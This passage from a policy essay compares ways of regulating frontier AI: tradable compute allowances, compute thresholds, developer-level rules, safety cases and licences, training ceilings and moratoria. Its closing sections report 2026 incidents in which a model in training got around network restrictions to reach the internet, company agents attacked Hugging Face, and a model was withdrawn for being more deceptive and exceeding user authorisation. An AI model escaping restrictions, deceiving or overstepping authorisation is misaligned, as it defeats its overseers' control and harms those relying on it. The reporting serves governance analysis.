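| Moratorium | The covered activity stops | Anything outside the covered activity |

### Why a regulator might refuse trade

Suppose that a single AI system could cause a catastrophe on its own. Write pᵢ(xᵢ) for the chance that developer i causes it when using xᵢ units of compute. If these chances are small, the total risk is roughly their sum. When A sells one unit to B, the total changes by about

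p′_B(x_B) − p′_A(x_A),

where p′ is the risk that one more unit adds. For carbon dioxide the equivalent difference is zero, but for AI it would be zero only by coincidence. B may have weaker safeguards than A, or B's run may already be larger, and risk may rise faster than size.

In the first example, trade moved A from 70 units to 55 and B from 70 to 85. If each developer puts all its compute into one run and risk rises with the square of its size, the trade increases total risk by about 5%. If risk rises with the fourth power, the increase is 28%.

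A regulator that knew each developer's p′ could correct for this with an exchange rate, as Christoph's multiplier is meant to do. So the case against trade is strongest where nobody can estimate p′, or where risk jumps once a run reaches a certain size. A fixed exchange rate can't account for such a jump, because the last unit before it adds almost no risk and the next adds a great deal.

In the same example, forbidding trade makes the cuts cost 450 more, and A, which can cut cheaply, loses the 112.5 it would have gained from selling allowances. Individual limits also let each newcomer add to the total risk, whereas under a tradable cap a newcomer would have to buy allowances from somebody else.

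### Compute thresholds

Two thresholds were in force in late 2026. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies above 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models covered by the two laws. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, a training run at the European threshold costs about $21 million and one at the Californian threshold about $210 million.

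These duties add fairly little work for a careful developer, since it would do much of the testing anyway. But they all take effect at the threshold, so a developer planning a run 5% above it can avoid every duty by trimming the run slightly, even if it could have met them easily.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that thresholds for models go out of date too quickly. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶. The same month, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

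They also list questions that a legal definition of training compute has to answer:

- Does it include the operations that produced artificial training data?
- If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice?
- If a model keeps learning from its users, does all its computing count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover a small model built on that design?

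Each question has several reasonable answers. If American states chose different answers, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another, even if both states set it at the same number.

Thresholds are slow to reflect new information. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's threshold is set by statute, so legislators have to amend it. A law could instead refer directly to dangerous capabilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

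### Regulating developers instead of models

They propose regulating the company instead. The rules might cover, for example, any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare AI to banking, where a failure inside the company can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a batch of medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI systems also change constantly, and their safety depends on how the company monitors and protects them.

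Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful systems, or hire someone who sabotages its safety monitoring. It might also own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that has the dangerous knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each would pass a test alone.

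Trade makes little sense for duties such as security, because good security at one company doesn't protect another company's secrets. A developer with good security therefore pays only for its own precautions, and nobody pays it to take more.

A spending trigger exempts start-ups, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer updates because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. Regulators can also ask about new training methods as a company adopts them. But a dangerous developer might stay below the trigger by spending $900 million, or much less if it is unusually efficient. California's law, passed after their paper appeared, combines the two approaches by using both the model's compute and the company's revenue.

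### Licences and safety cases

A threshold lets a developer go ahead if it performs its duties, while a licence requires it to wait for approval. The evidence for approval would usually take the form of a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the aviation and nuclear industries already use.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for an AI system's safety. A developer could show that the system can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it can be trusted even though it is capable of causing one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

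*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as covering one system in a given context, so its approval would be no use to another developer. Trading could become possible if safety cases produced reliable numbers. Anthropic describes the ideal as a bound on the probability of catastrophe. If the limit were 1% and a developer could prove that its risk was at most 0.2%, a regulator could in principle let it sell the unused 0.8 percentage points. Without such numbers, the reviewer can only accept or reject the case.

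OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines cover how a company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and set up alerts that can pause a run automatically. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If three managers each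 missed a dangerous run 30% of the time and their mistakes were independent, about 3% of dangerous runs would get past them all. But they would read the same document and work for the same company, so their mistakes would probably overlap.

Those guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a wider process with three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Moving in stages lets a company learn from small failures. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that employees' use of a long-running model had revealed failures that earlier tests missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

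A government licensing such models would have to decide who reviews the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors.

Licences adapt to new information better than the other three forms, because each decision can draw on the latest evidence. But they give developers little reason to be safer than the standard requires, since a developer whose system poses a 0.1% risk gets the same licence as one whose system barely meets a 1% limit. Even a developer that can easily prove its system is safe has to prepare the evidence and wait for the review.

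### A formal argument for testing first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* why case-by-case approval can do better than a tax. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it exposes more people. Developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't tell how optimistic.

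Suppose each of a million users would gain 10 a year from a system, and the system is either harmless or causes 50 of harm to other people per user. Society puts the chance that it is harmful at 30%, so the expected harm per user is 15, more than the gain. The developer puts the chance at 10%, which makes the expected harm 5, less than the gain. Suppose also that a one-year trial on 1,000 people would show whether the system is harmful.

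By society's estimate, the trial has an expected cost of 5 per user, or 5,000 in total. It also has a 70% chance of showing that everyone can use the system the following year, for a gain of 10 million, so it is clearly worthwhile. But if the government taxes the developer only for harm that occurs, the developer expects to pay 5 per user, less than the 10 it can charge, so it releases the system to everyone in the first year, at an expected loss to society of 5 million.

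A tax based on society's estimate of the harm would discourage immediate release, but the developer would still run too large a trial because it overestimates the chance of good news. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to get a lower tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues give the regulator two decisions. The regulator first approves full release or sets the size of a trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model this gives the best possible outcome, even if the harm would exceed what the developer could pay. A tax could achieve the same outcome only by confiscating the developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the right scale of release, so it would in effect be a limit.

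This result assumes that society's estimate is correct. If the developer's estimate of 10% were correct instead, immediate release would have gained 5 million in the first year, and the trial would have lost nearly all of that gain.

The model also depends on the assumptions that harm grows in proportion to the number of users and that the developer can withdraw the system. Neither holds for the dangers that give the strongest reasons to ban trade. If one user in a trial of 1,000 can make a virus with the system's help, the small trial carries much of the danger of a full release. A company also can't recall a model that has been stolen or published for download. For such dangers, the regulator needs evidence from sealed tests before any outsider uses the system, and perhaps before training finishes.

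### Ceilings on every training run

A ceiling goes further than a licence because no evidence lets a developer exceed it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the following limits, in a paper for MIRI:

| Training run | Rule | Rental cost at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | $21,000 |
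| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | $2.1 million |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | |

The costs come from the earlier assumptions about chips, not from the paper. The ban begins at a tenth of the compute that triggers duties in the EU and a hundredth of California's threshold. It would prohibit new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing models.

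Like the If Anyone Builds It treaty, the agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. The largest of these would take about 18 days to complete a run of 10²² operations and five years to complete one of 10²⁴, so a developer could fairly easily use one to break the approval rule but would struggle to reach the banned size.

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap also put the ban at 10²⁴ operations but began regulating at 10²¹. Its members would review the limits at least once a year, and an international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely. A country could leave with six months' notice.

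Trade would defeat this kind of limit. Suppose ten developers each have permission for a run of 10²⁴ operations. If nine of them sold theirs to the tenth, it could carry out a single run of 10²⁵ without changing the total. Scher and colleagues don't discuss trading, but their reasoning rules it out. They fear that one superintelligent system could permanently disempower humanity, so restraint by nine developers wouldn't make up for the tenth's larger run.

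The agreement would set a low ceiling on compute because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous system, and setting the ceiling too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute, so the agreement would also ban some research on algorithms. The United States and China would lead an executive council, kept as small as practical so that it could change the rules quickly.

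A ceiling does no harm to a developer that never wanted a larger run, but it can seriously set back one that wanted a large run for a harmless purpose and could have proved that it was harmless. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and they point out that governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely.

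### Moratoria

A moratorium stops an activity altogether, at least for a time, and it can be narrow or broad. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, until it can be done safely. A much broader statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

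*AI 2040* compares a near-total pause, Plan S, with Plan A, which lets compute grow under limits. The main argument against Plan S is that the pause would eventually break down and the race would resume where it had stopped. One answer is to make a restart take years by destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines that could replace them, and dispersing the engineers who know how to build them.

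But scarcity would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 0.002% as much compute as the American cap for 2032 under Plan A, but under Plan S it might have the largest AI cluster in the world. If negotiations over a restart were still continuing in 2040, its researchers might have made their algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and might be a few years from automating AI research. It isn't obvious whether this danger outweighs the benefit of a slower restart.

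Developers that could have proceeded safely lose the most from a moratorium. In the auction example, developer Y's training run was worth $7 billion after subtracting its expected harm, but a moratorium would stop it along with X's more dangerous run. Companies would also have less reason to fund safety research unless the results could help end the moratorium, so the conditions for lifting it are important. Researchers could still study existing models and work on theory, but they would learn less about how larger systems behave.

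### Pauses without a law

The pauses of 2026 offer some evidence on whether limits hold when no law requires them. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring increased the compute needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20%.

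On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around the company's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded what users had authorised. OpenAI hoped to use Astra's base model for later systems. Anthropic delayed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

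These companies therefore made real sacrifices without a legal order. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI's followed failures that it could hardly ignore. Each company also decided for itself when to resume. AiNews quotes a clause in OpenAI's safety framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed. Still, if several developers adopted such a clause, one careless company could lead all of them to loosen their limits.

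Companies can also deliver less than they committed to. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The company signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the pledge. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused.

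On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared standards. Without them, a developer that pauses cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

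The proposed thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because the company's internal code produces them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
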